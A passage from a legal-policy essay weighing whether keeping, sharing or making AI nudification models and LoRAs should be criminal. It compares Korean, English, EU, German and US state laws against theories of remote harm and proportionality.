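She could reply that she is less safe when thousands of men keep such models. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, discuss harms that many people cause together, such as polluting a river. One person's rubbish doesn't threaten anyone's health, but the combined rubbish does, and each person who dumps some contributes directly to the damage. A model that nobody runs makes no comparable contribution to harm, except perhaps by adding to women's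 fear of what its owner might do.

A British government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes offenders who train ordinary AI models on vast quantities of child abuse imagery. The children in those images could reasonably object to anyone keeping the resulting model, even if nobody can recover an image from it. Women could object in the same way to a model trained on sexual deepfakes of them. This objection resembles the case against keeping stolen goods, which depends on where the goods came from and whether the keeper knows. It would not apply to the many explicit models that were probably trained on drawings or commercial pornography.

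Sharing a general nudification model doesn't wrong any particular woman either. The objection to sharing it is that it helps others do wrong, and the strength of that objection depends on what they were likely to do with the model.

### Demand

With images, demand clearly causes harm. The Korean deepfake seller's 112 customers ordered pictures that would not otherwise have existed.

Demand for models can encourage people to make them, just as demand for images can. According to the British factsheet, offenders sell adapted models to one another at a significant profit, and some Civitai users paid others to make LoRAs of particular women. Someone who pays for such a model is much like the buyer of a deepfake, though one step further from the image. But many models are free. Each download may encourage the fine-tuner a little, since hosts display download counts, but one fewer would hardly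 make them stop.

Demand for models may reduce demand for images, because someone with a working model at home doesn't need to buy deepfakes from a Telegram channel. He may make far more images of women he knows than he would have bought, but that harm comes from making the images, which is already a crime in South Korea, and not from supporting a market for them.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), a case about sexual images of children who did not exist. The government argued that computer-generated images helped sustain the market for images of real children. The Court answered that if the two were indistinguishable, the legal substitutes would drive the illegal images out of the market.

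The demand argument isn't needed to justify punishing people who share models, because they are suppliers. If one in a hundred of the 363,060 downloads of the "Nudify" add-on led to a single picture of a real woman, that would be more than 3,600 pictures. Nobody knows the true rate, but uploading a popular file multiplies whatever harm it does in a way that keeping a copy does not.

### Proof, and makers out of reach

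Police can find a model on a disk as easily as a picture, but the model proves much less. It shows only that its owner could have made deepfakes, or anything else the model can produce, while a deepfake on a phone is itself the forbidden item.

Ease of proof also can't make conduct wrong. In *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, a review of a book by the criminal-law theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, Ferzan (2013) criticises the idea that a legislature may draft a law too broadly because a precise one would miss some offenders. She points out that a lower burden of proof would likewise convict more guilty people, but would also punish innocent people.

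Prosecutors have good reason to like possession charges. The American scholar William Stuntz observed in 2001 that possessing burglar's tools is much easier to prove than burglary, so it tends to produce more guilty pleas. Figures from another scholar, Markus Dubber, suggest that about a fifth of prison sentences in New York in 1998 were for possession offences, mostly involving drugs. A ban on possessing models could become popular with prosecutors for the same reason, whether or not it reached the people who did the most harm.

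An offence of possessing a nudification model would help most against someone who had made deepfakes and deleted them but kept the model. If the pictures were still on his computer, the police would hardly need the model. If he had never made any, the offence would punish him for something he might do.

A ban on models would also apply to old files. Under the Supreme Court of Korea's reasoning about old deepfakes, someone who downloaded a folder of models in 2023 would become an offender the day the ban took effect. The owner of a deepfake can tell what to delete by looking at it, but someone with a hundred LoRAs, some of them labelled "Test model", may not know which ones are illegal. A legislature should at least give people time to check their models and delete the illegal ones, which Korea's 2024 amendment did not do for images.

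The fourth reason applies differently to models. When a deepfake was made abroad, the person who keeps it may be the only one the Korean police can charge. But if someone in South Korea makes a deepfake with a foreign model, prosecutors can charge him with the more serious crime of making it. The people out of reach are the model's fine-tuner and host. That is a reason to charge anyone in South Korea who passes their files on, since he continues their distribution. It is a weaker reason to charge someone who only has a copy, because it may not yet have been used to make a deepfake.

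### The choice between the model and the picture

The main objection to punishing people for keeping a model is that nobody is wronged until someone chooses a victim and runs it, whereas the person shown in a stored deepfake has already been wronged. Criminal-law theorists call this problem remote harm.

In *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*, Dennis Baker defines remote harm as conduct that would be harmless if it did not encourage an independent person to commit a crime. Baker objects to begging laws that aim to prevent other people's crimes in the area, because such laws punish beggars for consequences the beggars did not intend. In a chapter on the same subject, Baker applies the idea to guns, because the harm from widespread possession depends on the owner or someone else choosing to misuse a gun.

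This objection applies to a developer who releases a general-purpose model or an artist who shares a LoRA for drawing nudes, but not to someone who advertises a model for undressing classmates, who can hardly claim not to have intended the result.

Simester and von Hirsch try to explain when one person should answer for another's choice. In Ferzan's summary, a legislator weighs the gravity and likelihood of the eventual harm against the value of the conduct and the loss of liberty, then checks for barriers such as privacy and free expression. They think this is insufficient for remote harms, because a high enough probability of harm could justify punishing people for what strangers do. So they also require that the person was involved in the later wrong in a way that makes it fair to hold him responsible. Advising or encouraging the wrongdoer meets this requirement, but doing something that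 others may imitate does not.

On one view, a supplier's liability depends on the product's core function. Cars have legitimate uses, but military flamethrowers do not, so supplying one expresses support for its use. In borderline cases, prosecutors would have to prove that the supplier intended a criminal use. A base model is like a car, while a model adapted to undress real women that does little else is closer to the flamethrower. A general model for explicit images is a borderline case, so on this view a person who shares one should be guilty only if they intend others to use it on people who have not consented.

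The core-function test is less helpful for someone who merely keeps a model, because any later misuse would be his own choice. Simester and von Hirsch think that banning harmless conduct because it might tempt someone to do harm later treats an adult like a child who lacks self-control. Ferzan tests this with the example of Bob, who buys burglar's tools to break into a house where he plans to kill someone. Punishing Bob for having both the tools and the intention is easier to justify than punishing someone who simply owns a crowbar. But Bob could still change his mind, so Ferzan thinks that punishing him before he puts anyone at risk also punishes him for what he is predicted to do.

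Ferzan would still let the state stop Bob, because someone who forms such a plan and acts on it has no right to complain if others stop him. This suggests a remedy short of punishment for owners of nudification models. If police found a model and messages in which its owner planned to use it on a neighbour, a court could order them to confiscate the computer or delete the model. That would protect the neighbour without treating the owner as though he had already made the picture.

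Duff and Marshall offer the best argument for a broader ban. They separate two reasons for punishing conduct that theorists often confuse. The conduct may itself be harmful or dangerous, or punishing it may efficiently prevent harm. For example, some drivers over the alcohol limit know from tests that they can still drive safely, so their driving isn't dangerous, but a fixed limit may prevent more deaths than requiring each driver to judge their own fitness.

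Duff and Marshall make the same point about guns. If the law told people only to take reasonable care not to help criminals, nobody would know what it required, so legislators have good reason to set rules on licences and storage. Some people who break those rules will be as safe as those who follow them. Duff and Marshall accept that punishing these rule-breakers may still be justified, though not because they were dangerous. On this approach, a ban on keeping nudification models would not have to assume that every owner was about to make a fake nude image of someone.

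A ban on keeping models can be justified as prevention only if it prevents something, but most people who undress photographs seem to use services, and the ban would not affect them. Unlike drivers, who have a numerical limit to follow, people who download explicit models have no agreed measure of how specialised a model may be. A broad ban would also cover people with no bad purpose, such as a performer who had trained a LoRA on herself or a researcher testing safeguards. Ferzan argues that courts should not punish someone they know to be harmless, even if legislators can't draft a narrower rule. Justifying the offence would therefore depend partly on including defences for consent and research.

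### A LoRA of a classmate

The objection about choosing a victim does not apply to every model. Suppose a student collects 20 photographs of a classmate, trains an identity LoRA on them and saves it with a compatible explicit model. He has chosen his victim before any deepfake exists, and he only has to type a prompt to make one. If she found the files, she could complain that he had targeted her in particular, a complaint no other woman could make about them.

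A LoRA made to depict a particular woman is like a secretly copied key to her flat. A man who copies his neighbour's key has done something to her even if he never uses it, and she has every reason to demand it back. The same isn't true of a man who owns a set of lock picks, though he could break into many homes. People make LoRAs of particular victims for child abuse too. The British factsheet mentions a web page with links to adapted models of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. Having such a model seems to wrong the child it depicts even if nobody runs it.

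The first of the four reasons therefore applies strongly both to the student who keeps the LoRA and to anyone who shares it. Sharing is worse because if he posts the LoRA to a class chat, other pupils can make as many pictures of her as they like, and deleting his copy will not stop them. The person who commissioned the LoRA is like the buyer of a deepfake, since his payment caused somebody to make a tool aimed at her.

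But the sexual purpose is essential. A fan may make a LoRA of a singer for concert posters, and a widower may make one of his wife. Their files could look much like the student's. Mai and colleagues observe that proving an offence may require evidence that a model combined someone's identity with nude or sexual imagery, and that researchers cannot yet reliably establish this. The prosecutor would have to rely on the student's messages, his file names, and the explicit model beside the LoRA. If he had also written sexual prompts with her name in them, there would be little doubt about his purpose.

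The argument also covers fewer cases as models improve. An editing model can work from one photograph, so the same student could keep a general model and a folder of her holiday pictures. He would be just as able to make a fake nude of her, but neither the model nor the folder would be unusual. A law could treat the two together as a tool aimed at her if he had clearly prepared to use them that way. If it punished everyone who had an editing model and photographs of classmates, it would apply to a large share of the students at any school.

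### Burglary tools, hacking programs and abuse manuals

Legislators have punished people for possessing tools and instructions before, and have mainly based guilt on the user's intent, the purpose the item was designed for, or its content.

Under English law, whether carrying a burglary tool is a crime depends on intent. Section 25 of the Theft Act 1968 makes it a crime to have with you, away from home, any article for use in a burglary or theft. Carrying a crowbar is therefore a crime only if the person carrying it intends it for that use. If somebody made or adapted the article for burglary, a court may treat that as evidence of intent.

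The rule works best when the circumstances reveal the purpose, as when the police stop a man with a crowbar and gloves in a stranger's garden at night. A model on a home computer rarely has such evidence around it, and the 1968 offence would not apply at home anyway. Parliament removed that limit for fraud in the Fraud Act 2006, which punishes people for possessing articles for use in fraud, expressly including computer programs and data, wherever they keep them. So England already has an offence that covers keeping a digital tool at home, but the prosecution still has to prove the intended use.

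Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the cybercrime treaty that South Korea has been considering, covers programs designed or adapted primarily to commit certain computer crimes, and requires proof that the accused meant them to be used for such a crime. According to the treaty's official explanatory report, the drafters limited the article to programs made "primarily" for crime as a compromise. Prosecutors would rarely have been able to prove a case if it covered only programs with no lawful use, and liability would have depended entirely on intent if it covered every program that could be misused.

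The article also does not apply to authorised testing or to protecting a computer system. A country may opt out of most of it, including the ban on possession, but must still punish people who sell or distribute stolen passwords and similar access data. The treaty's drafters were evidently much surer about punishing supply than possession.

In 2007 Germany added section 202c to its criminal code, which punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. The wording left unclear which programs counted as designed for crime, and security testers use many of the same programs as criminals. Some developers took their tools offline or moved them abroad. The head of a security company, a university teacher and a computer user filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court.

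In May 2009 the court declined to hear their complaints because it found that the law did not put them at real risk. It held that a program is illegal only if its developer intended a criminal use and there is outward evidence of that intent, such as the program's design or advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, is not enough. Testers sometimes need genuine malware, which does meet that standard, but they are not guilty because they are not preparing a crime.

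The ruling gave the security industry the protection that the statute had left in doubt. It also lets anyone distribute a dual-use program, even if many of its users are criminals. Applied to models, the German approach would not cover Stable Diffusion, and probably not general explicit models either. It would cover a LoRA that its maker advertised for undressing women without their knowledge. But a maker who labeled the same file "for artistic use only" would be much harder to convict, unless the purpose was clear from the file itself.

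Britain's ban on child abuse manuals is based on what they contain. Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it a crime to possess any item containing advice or guidance about abusing children sexually, and the prosecution does not have to prove that the possessor meant to follow it. Possessors have a defence if they had a legitimate reason for keeping the item, if they had not looked at it and had no reason to suspect what it was, or if someone sent it to them unasked and they got rid of it within a reasonable time.

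| Offence | What separates the guilty from others | Keeping the item at home |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary tools (England) | Intended use in burglary or theft | Not covered |
| Fraud tools (England) | Intended use in fraud | Covered |
| Hacking tools (Budapest Convention) | Main purpose of the design, and intended use | Covered, but countries may opt out |
| Hacking programs (Germany) | Developer's criminal purpose, and preparation of a crime | Only obtaining is covered |
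| Child abuse manuals (Britain) | Content, subject to defences | Covered |

A definition based on content can become outdated. The original manuals offence did not cover advice on making realistic fake photographs. In March 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered a guide to generating such images with a mainstream AI model. In May it found another on training models with existing abuse images. According to the British factsheet, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the offence to these guides, so the gap lasted at least three years after the first discovery. The factsheet gives the number of AI images and videos the charity has found but not the number of convictions over manuals, so it is hard to tell whether the ban has kept manuals out of circulation.

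The manuals offence is easier to defend than a ban on nudification models would be, because hardly anyone has an innocent use for advice on abusing children. The same would be true of a tutorial on undressing classmates in photos without their consent, but not of a tutorial on inpainting, even if a reader could easily use it to make the same images.

The hacking laws are the closest precedent because they deal with software that has both lawful and criminal users. Requiring both a criminal design and a criminal purpose protects lawful users well, but prosecutors then have to prove both.

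### Limits under the US Constitution

The contrast between images and tools matters especially in American law, because judges have to decide whether a possession ban restricts free speech. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make it a crime merely to possess obscene material at home.

Georgia had offered two arguments that resemble the case for banning models. It said obscene films might lead people to commit sexual crimes, and the judges replied that the state should rely on education and punishing those crimes. It also said distribution was hard to prove without a ban on possession. The judges doubted this and added that it would not justify the ban even if true.

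*Osborne* made an exception for child abuse images because the state was protecting the children in the pictures, not trying to control the viewer's thoughts. Twelve years later, *Ashcroft* limited the exception. Mai and colleagues summarise the ruling as holding that the Constitution protects wholly computer-generated pictures unless they are obscene or show an identifiable real child. The judges reasoned that images of imaginary children record no crime and create no victims, and that any link to later abuse was indirect because it depended on someone deciding to commit another crime.

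A general nudification model looks much more like the images in *Ashcroft* than those in *Osborne*, because it records no wrong to anyone and the harm depends on how someone later chooses to use it. A sexual identity LoRA of a real child is closer to *Osborne*. To ban possession of a LoRA of an adult, a legislature would have to argue that protecting her privacy is important enough to justify a new exception. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it is, even for images.

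However, free-speech law may not protect models at all. In *Stanley* the judges added that states could still punish possession of other things, such as drugs, guns and stolen goods. American courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, but they have not settled whether weights, which few people could read, should count. If a court regarded a model mainly as a device, the state could defend a ban much more easily.

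### Proportionality in Korea

South Korea's Constitutional Court decides whether a restriction on a right is proportionate by considering whether the law has a legitimate purpose, whether it is a suitable means to that purpose, whether a milder measure would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the burden. The court appears not to have ruled on the offence of possessing illegal sexual recordings of adults, real or deepfaked, but it has considered the consequences of possessing CSAM.

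In June 2023 the court ruled by six votes to two that a lifetime ban on civil service jobs for people convicted of possessing child pornography was excessive, according to Asia Economy's *Excluding Public Officials from Appointment for Possession of Child Pornography is Unconstitutional* (2023). The ban had stopped two men, fined 5 million won and 7 million won for possession, from becoming civil servants. The majority accepted the ban's purpose and thought it a suitable means, but found that it applied even to jobs unrelated to children, regardless of how serious the offence was or how likely the person was to reoffend. The majority also regarded simple possession as less blameworthy than other offences against minors.

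One of the two men had kept only a link to a cloud folder on his phone, which would not count as possession under the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on links. Heo reports in *Child and Adolescent Pornography 'Link Storage'* that the Supreme Court also upheld the acquittal of a man charged with possession after he bought a link to a Telegram room with 211 illegal items. These decisions interpreted a statute and set no constitutional limit, but they show that Korean judges take seriously the difference between having an image and having a way to get one.

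The Constitutional Court has been far less lenient about distribution. Heo reports that it unanimously upheld a three-year minimum sentence for distributing CSAM. In June 2026 it also upheld a five-year minimum for distributing virtual child sexual material for profit, as Park Sang-hyuk reports in *헌재 "'가상 아동 성착취물'도 징역 5년 이상, 합헌"* (2026). The second ruling suggests that the court does not require harm to a real child for a severe sentence, which makes Korean constitutional law more favourable to a ban on tools than American law.

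Those rulings do more to support punishing people for selling nudification models than for keeping them. The third question would be the hardest for a ban on keeping them, because the state could use milder measures, such as requiring proof of intent, limiting the ban to models of particular people, or confiscating models without a criminal conviction. It could also act against hosts. In October 2025 the court upheld a duty on certain online services to filter uploads for illegally filmed intimate content. Open Net Korea's *Regretting the Constitutional Court’s Decision Upholding the “Nth Room Prevention Act”* (2026) objects that screening every video before publication amounts to censorship. The same objection would apply to screening every model, but the ruling suggests that the court might allow such screening.

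A short maximum sentence and an exception for people with a lawful reason would each make a ban on possessing models easier to defend. An automatic lifelong penalty would be very hard to defend, since the court rejected one for people who possessed images of actual abuse.

### Teenagers who download a tool

Teenagers make up about half of South Korea's suspects in online sexual offences, so a ban on possessing models would apply to many of them. The argument for including them is that the police could intervene before anyone was hurt. A boy with a sexual LoRA of a classmate may be minutes away from making a picture that other pupils will keep for years. If the police could act only once the picture existed, they would often be too late to protect the classmate. A juvenile court can order supervision or education instead of prison, so an early case might also help the boy. A clear ban would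 also give parents and teachers a definite rule to teach children about these files.

One objection to punishing adults is also weaker for teenagers. Simester and von Hirsch object that preventive bans treat an adult like a child who can't resist temptation, but a 14-year-old is a child, and the state already keeps alcohol and gambling from teenagers for that reason.

But this is a stronger reason to keep the tools away from teenagers than to punish those who get them. A person who may lack self-control is less to blame for giving in to temptation, and still less to blame for having the means to do so. The supplier is more to blame. Duff and Marshall note that an adult who leaves a gun within a young child's reach cannot so easily shift responsibility for the harm the child causes. Teenagers are more responsible than young children, but the point applies in part to someone who promotes a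 nudification model in a school chat room.

A strict possession offence would also catch people who download a model out of curiosity. A teenager may download one because friends are talking about it, try it on a photograph of himself and forget about it. He would be committing an offence until he deleted the file. He might also be afraid to tell a teacher that a friend had used the model on a girl in their class, because he would have to admit to having it himself.

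Song Ju-yong and Oh Young-geun (2025) point out in *아동·청소년의 성적자기결정권과 형법적 개입의 한계* that Korean law permits some consensual sexual acts between people close in age but makes no such exception for sexual images of minors. They consider this unconstitutional. A ban on models could repeat the problem if, for instance, it treated a 17-year-old who made a LoRA of herself the same way as a boy who made one of her in secret.

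The case for punishment is strongest when a teenager has prepared to make sexual images of a particular person, or has given others the means to do so. If a teenager has only downloaded a general model, deleting it and talking to his parents would protect classmates about as well as prosecuting him, and he would be more likely to ask for help if something went wrong.

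## How existing laws treat people who make, share or keep nudification tools

Article 14-2 has no paragraph on tools, so a Korean prosecutor can charge someone over a nudification model only as an accomplice to someone else's deepfake. Article 32 of the Criminal Act punishes anyone who helps another person commit a crime, but less severely than the main offender. Under the general rule on reduced sentences, an accomplice to making a sexual deepfake faces at most three and a half years in prison, instead of seven.

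### What Korean accomplice liability can reach

The Supreme Court of Korea applied this rule to software in 2007, in a case about Soribada, a file-sharing program whose users copied music illegally. It held that a person can help with a crime before it begins, without knowing who will commit it or when. Providing the program while realising that people may well use it to copy music illegally is enough. In 2021, in a case about links to pirated videos, the court added that the help must make a real contribution to the crime, for example by making it more likely to succeed.

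On these principles, a fine-tuner who advertises a LoRA for undressing classmates is an accomplice if somebody uses it for that. A base-model developer also knows that some strangers will misuse the model, so a broad reading of the 2007 decision might cover the developer too. But Soribada's operators ran servers that connected users, and they carried on after record companies complained. A developer who publishes weights and has no further contact with users is much less involved in the crime.

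A more serious limit is that nobody can be an accomplice unless someone has at least tried to make a sexual deepfake, because the sexual violence statute punishes attempts under Article 14-2 but not preparation. If police find a LoRA of a schoolgirl's face online and cannot show that anyone has run it, they cannot charge the uploader as an accomplice to making a deepfake. They also cannot charge someone as an accomplice for keeping a model on a laptop, since that helps nobody else.

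No other Korean law appears to fill the gap. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to label realistic synthetic pictures, but an undressing service could label its pictures and keep operating. Huh Young's bill would extend the existing offences to pictures of fictional people, but not to the software that makes them.

### The English ban on supplying tools

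Since 29 June 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for generating intimate images of adults, even if nobody uses it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* created the offence by adding section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

Section 66I applies to any "thing" for creating "purported intimate images" of a person, or for facilitating their creation. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the wording covers weights. It can also cover a LoRA, even though a LoRA is only part of a tool, because a part can still facilitate the creation of such images.

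The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines the images that the offence covers. A purported intimate image is one that appears to be a photograph or film of a person but is not, or is not only, a real one. The offence therefore does not cover a model that draws anime characters. It probably does not cover a model that makes realistic pictures of imaginary women either, unless the model is also meant for pictures of real women.

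The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the accused made or supplied the thing for this use. The fine-tuner's own intention does not decide the case, though it largely would under the German rule on hacking programs. Writing "for artistic use only" beside a LoRA does little to help a fine-tuner if the sample pictures show well-known actresses without clothes.

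A tool is covered whether or not the person in the picture consents. A performer who sells a LoRA of herself is supplying a thing for creating intimate images of a person, just like someone who sells a LoRA of a neighbour. Consent matters only to the defence, under which the accused must prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown.

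This defence is much easier to establish for a service, which can refuse requests and close accounts, than for a fine-tuner, who can only filter the training pictures or vet the people who ask for the file. A court could conclude that a fine-tuner had done everything reasonable because so little was possible, or that the reasonable step was not to publish. The second conclusion would leave hardly any defence for openly sharing such a model.

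Section 66I does not cover possession, so someone who downloads a nudification model and keeps it commits no offence under the section. Someone who trains one at home may commit one, because making and adapting are crimes even if the result is never shared. A student who trains a LoRA to produce nudes of a classmate could therefore be guilty before he generates a picture. A friend who accepts a copy would not be guilty, but if he then merges the LoRA with an explicit checkpoint to get better results, a prosecutor could argue that he has adapted a tool. Courts will have to decide how much modification counts as adapting.

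Hanson and Levitt (2026), the ministers who wrote *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, said the ban would target those who design and supply the tools and profit from the distress they cause, rather than the individuals who use them. Their examples were apps, websites, AI models and bots. Users are already covered by section 66E of the same Act, which makes it a crime to create such an image without consent. The ministers' argument for targeting suppliers because they profit fits commercial services well, but it fits fine-tuners who give their models away less well, though the offence applies to them too.

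The ban also applies abroad to British nationals and companies incorporated in the United Kingdom, and managers who consent to a company's offence are personally guilty. The nudification company that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue traced to both England and Belize could not avoid the law by moving its servers. A foreigner who fine-tunes a model and uploads it to a foreign website would be much harder to prosecute.

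### The British offence that includes possession

The same Act contains a stricter offence for tools that produce child sexual abuse images. Section 46A, which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also adds to the 2003 statute, makes it a crime to possess, supply or offer a thing made or adapted for creating such images, or to make or adapt one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The official text still marks the section as prospective, meaning not yet in force, although the adult offence has applied since June.

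| | Adult images (section 66I) | Child abuse images (section 46A) |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting, supplying, offering | Yes | Yes |
| Possessing | No | Yes |
| Test | What a reasonable person would consider the tool to be for | Whether the tool was made or adapted for such images |
| Main defence | All reasonable steps against use without consent | No knowledge of what the tool was, and no cause to suspect |
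| Maximum sentence | 3 years | 5 years |
| Area | England and Wales | Whole United Kingdom, through parallel provisions |
| In force | Since 29 June 2026 | Not yet |

Possessors have two defences of their own. One protects people who did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what the file was. The other protects people who received the file without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. In both cases the accused has to prove the defence. This is harsher than in Korea, where the prosecutor probably has to prove that the owner of a deepfake knew what it was. For example, someone with a hundred unlabelled LoRAs, one of them illegal, would have to show that he had no reason to suspect that file.

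According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it targets offenders who optimise models specifically for abuse images. The words "made or adapted" support this, since Stable Diffusion was not made for that purpose. A separate power lets ministers authorise organisations to hold abuse-image models for testing.

The child offence is Britain's closest equivalent to a Korean-style possession rule for models, and it covers only tools with hardly any innocent use. Parliament considered both offences in the same bill but included possession only in the child offence. That suggests a deliberate choice, though the ministers' letter doesn't discuss what should happen to people who merely keep an adult tool.

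### The European Union's prohibition

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain systems that generate sexual images of real people. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the statute, shows the new wording in Article 5, the list of banned practices. Point (ba) covers realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material.

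The prohibition covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The first two acts, which concern supply, are prohibited if either of two conditions is met. One is that the system is intended to produce these images, which the provider's instructions and advertising help to establish. An app advertised as able to undress the person in any photograph clearly meets this condition.

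The other condition can apply to a general-purpose system. A regulator would have to show two things:

- The system's design, training or features make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A chatbot that generates nude images of strangers in response to plain requests, week after week, would meet both, but one that does so once, after an elaborate trick, and whose operator then fixes the flaw, probably would not. A downloadable system is harder to classify if the user can switch off its filter by deleting a line of code. A lawyer could argue that this change is trivial and that the filter was therefore never an adequate safeguard. Point (ba) also exempts edits that do not increase the exposure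 of intimate parts, so it does not cover software that only brightens a nude photograph.

The EU AI Act generally exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those that fall under Article 5's prohibitions. An undressing program is therefore just as illegal if its author publishes the code and charges nothing.

Private users are exempt from the ban on use, which applies only to a "deployer" who uses the system to make such images. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people engaged in personal, non-professional activity. A man who makes nude images of his colleagues from their photographs for his own amusement does not breach Article 5, even if national criminal law forbids it. Someone who sells such images from home, as the Korean deepfake seller did, is acting professionally and so breaches it.

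Many fine-tuners may not be covered for a related reason. Placing a system on the market means making it available for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that gives away weights to attract customers is acting commercially, but a hobbyist who uploads a LoRA for fun may not be, unless they take paid commissions. Archives that re-upload deleted models may also fall outside the definition, because those models have already been placed on the market.

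A bare weights file is probably not an "AI system". The Act defines a system as something that infers from its input how to generate output, and a weights file does nothing until other software loads it. A recital in the original 2024 Act explains that models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The lawmakers also named models when they wanted to include them, as in the definitions of market placement, which mention "an AI system or a general-purpose AI model". Points (ba) and (bb) mention only systems.

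On this reading, the prohibition doesn't cover a checkpoint or LoRA on its own, but it does cover a download that bundles the same file with a program and an "undress" button. Many uploads fall between the two because they include a few lines of code and instructions for running the model. The rule is only days old, and regulators might treat such an upload as a system. If they don't, a fine-tuner could stay within the law by leaving out the interface, and someone else could add it.

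The penalties for prohibited practices under the EU's AI Act are fines, not prison. As adopted in 2024, the Act set the maximum at €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

### Minnesota's ban and xAI's lawsuit

Minnesota has the broadest American law on nudification tools, but it is on hold. Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to nudify an image, and from nudifying images on a user's behalf. It also bars anyone from advertising such a service. The law took effect on 1 August 2026.

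The statute defines nudifying as altering or generating an image so that it realistically shows an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show. Its list of intimate parts comes from the state's criminal code and includes the inner thigh. Read literally, the ban could cover an app that takes a photo of a woman in trousers and shows her in a swimsuit. On that reading, it would cover underwear pictures, which may fall outside the Korean offence, but also ordinary swimwear advertising.

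The ban has no exception for consent and applies regardless of what the owner knew or intended. The state can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. A person shown in a nudified image can sue for up to three times the actual damages.

The main limit is an exemption for software that requires the user's "technical skill", which the statute defines as substantial, individualised technological or artistic skill and judgement in shaping the output. The exemption clearly protects ordinary photo-editing programs, which a skilled artist could always use to paint a nude body onto a photograph. Minnesota House Research Department (2026) summarises the exemption more loosely, as including "substantial application of the technology", which could cover much more software.

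This exemption matters more for open-weight models than for services. A user who installs a base model, finds a compatible LoRA, marks the clothing by hand and adjusts the settings may well be applying skill of that kind. If someone else packages the same files so that the user only has to upload a photograph, the exemption no longer applies. Minnesota's law therefore depends more on how much work a model leaves to the user than on what the model can do. Newer editing models that follow a one-sentence instruction leave the user very little work, so a general model could lose the exemption by becoming easier to use.

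Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Minnesota's nudification ban on 27 July 2026, arguing that the law restricts free speech too broadly and singles out speech by its content. AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, reports that the district court refused a temporary order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. Judge Donovan Frank found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. He reasoned that a company that really feared such harm would not have waited almost three months to sue, in a passage quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

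On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is weak evidence about whether the ban is constitutional. The district court's refusal to block the law is also weak evidence, because it rested mainly on delay and the lack of irreparable harm.

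Even a final judgment might settle little for open-weight models. xAI runs Grok on its own servers and told the court of appeals that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against undressing real people. It has also begun suing users who it alleges got around those protections. Someone who publishes weights can't defend themselves on either ground, but can argue that the law punishes them for publishing information.

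### Tennessee, Texas and federal law

*Tennessee House Bill HB0769* (Tennessee General Assembly, 2025) makes it a felony to keep, share or make a digital tool designed to create sexual material involving a minor, if the person knows what it is. The enacted version, Public Chapter 257, took effect on 1 July 2025 (Tennessee State Courts, 2025), when Britain's offence of possessing such AI tools was still in a bill.

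Under the bill as filed, courts deciding what a tool is for must consider, among other things, what the defendant said about it, how the supplier advertised it, what instructions came with it and whether it has legitimate uses. These factors let a court look beyond the file, though purpose is still difficult to prove. For an unmodified base model, the legitimate uses would probably be decisive.

LegiList's *HB 769*, a summary of the bill, lists prison terms of one to six years for possession, two to twelve for distribution and three to fifteen for production. The ranges for distribution and production correspond to less serious felony classes than those in the filed text, so either the summary or the filed text may not match the final law. Both treat possession as the least serious offence and production as the most serious. Korea also punishes possessing a sexual deepfake less severely than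 making or distributing one.

Texas relies on intent instead. Since January 2026, the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* has forbidden anyone to develop or distribute an AI system "with the sole intent" of producing illegal sexual deepfakes or CSAM. The word "sole" means that a developer who can point to any other genuine purpose, such as making explicit pictures of imaginary adults, has not broken the rule. A developer is also not liable merely because somebody else uses the system in a forbidden way.

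Enforcement is more lenient than in Minnesota. Only the attorney general can enforce the rule, and must first give the developer 60 days to correct the violation. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation that the developer could have corrected to $200,000 for one that cannot be corrected, plus daily amounts if the violation continues. It is unclear what correcting a violation would involve for published weights, since the developer can delete the download page but not the copies people have already downloaded.

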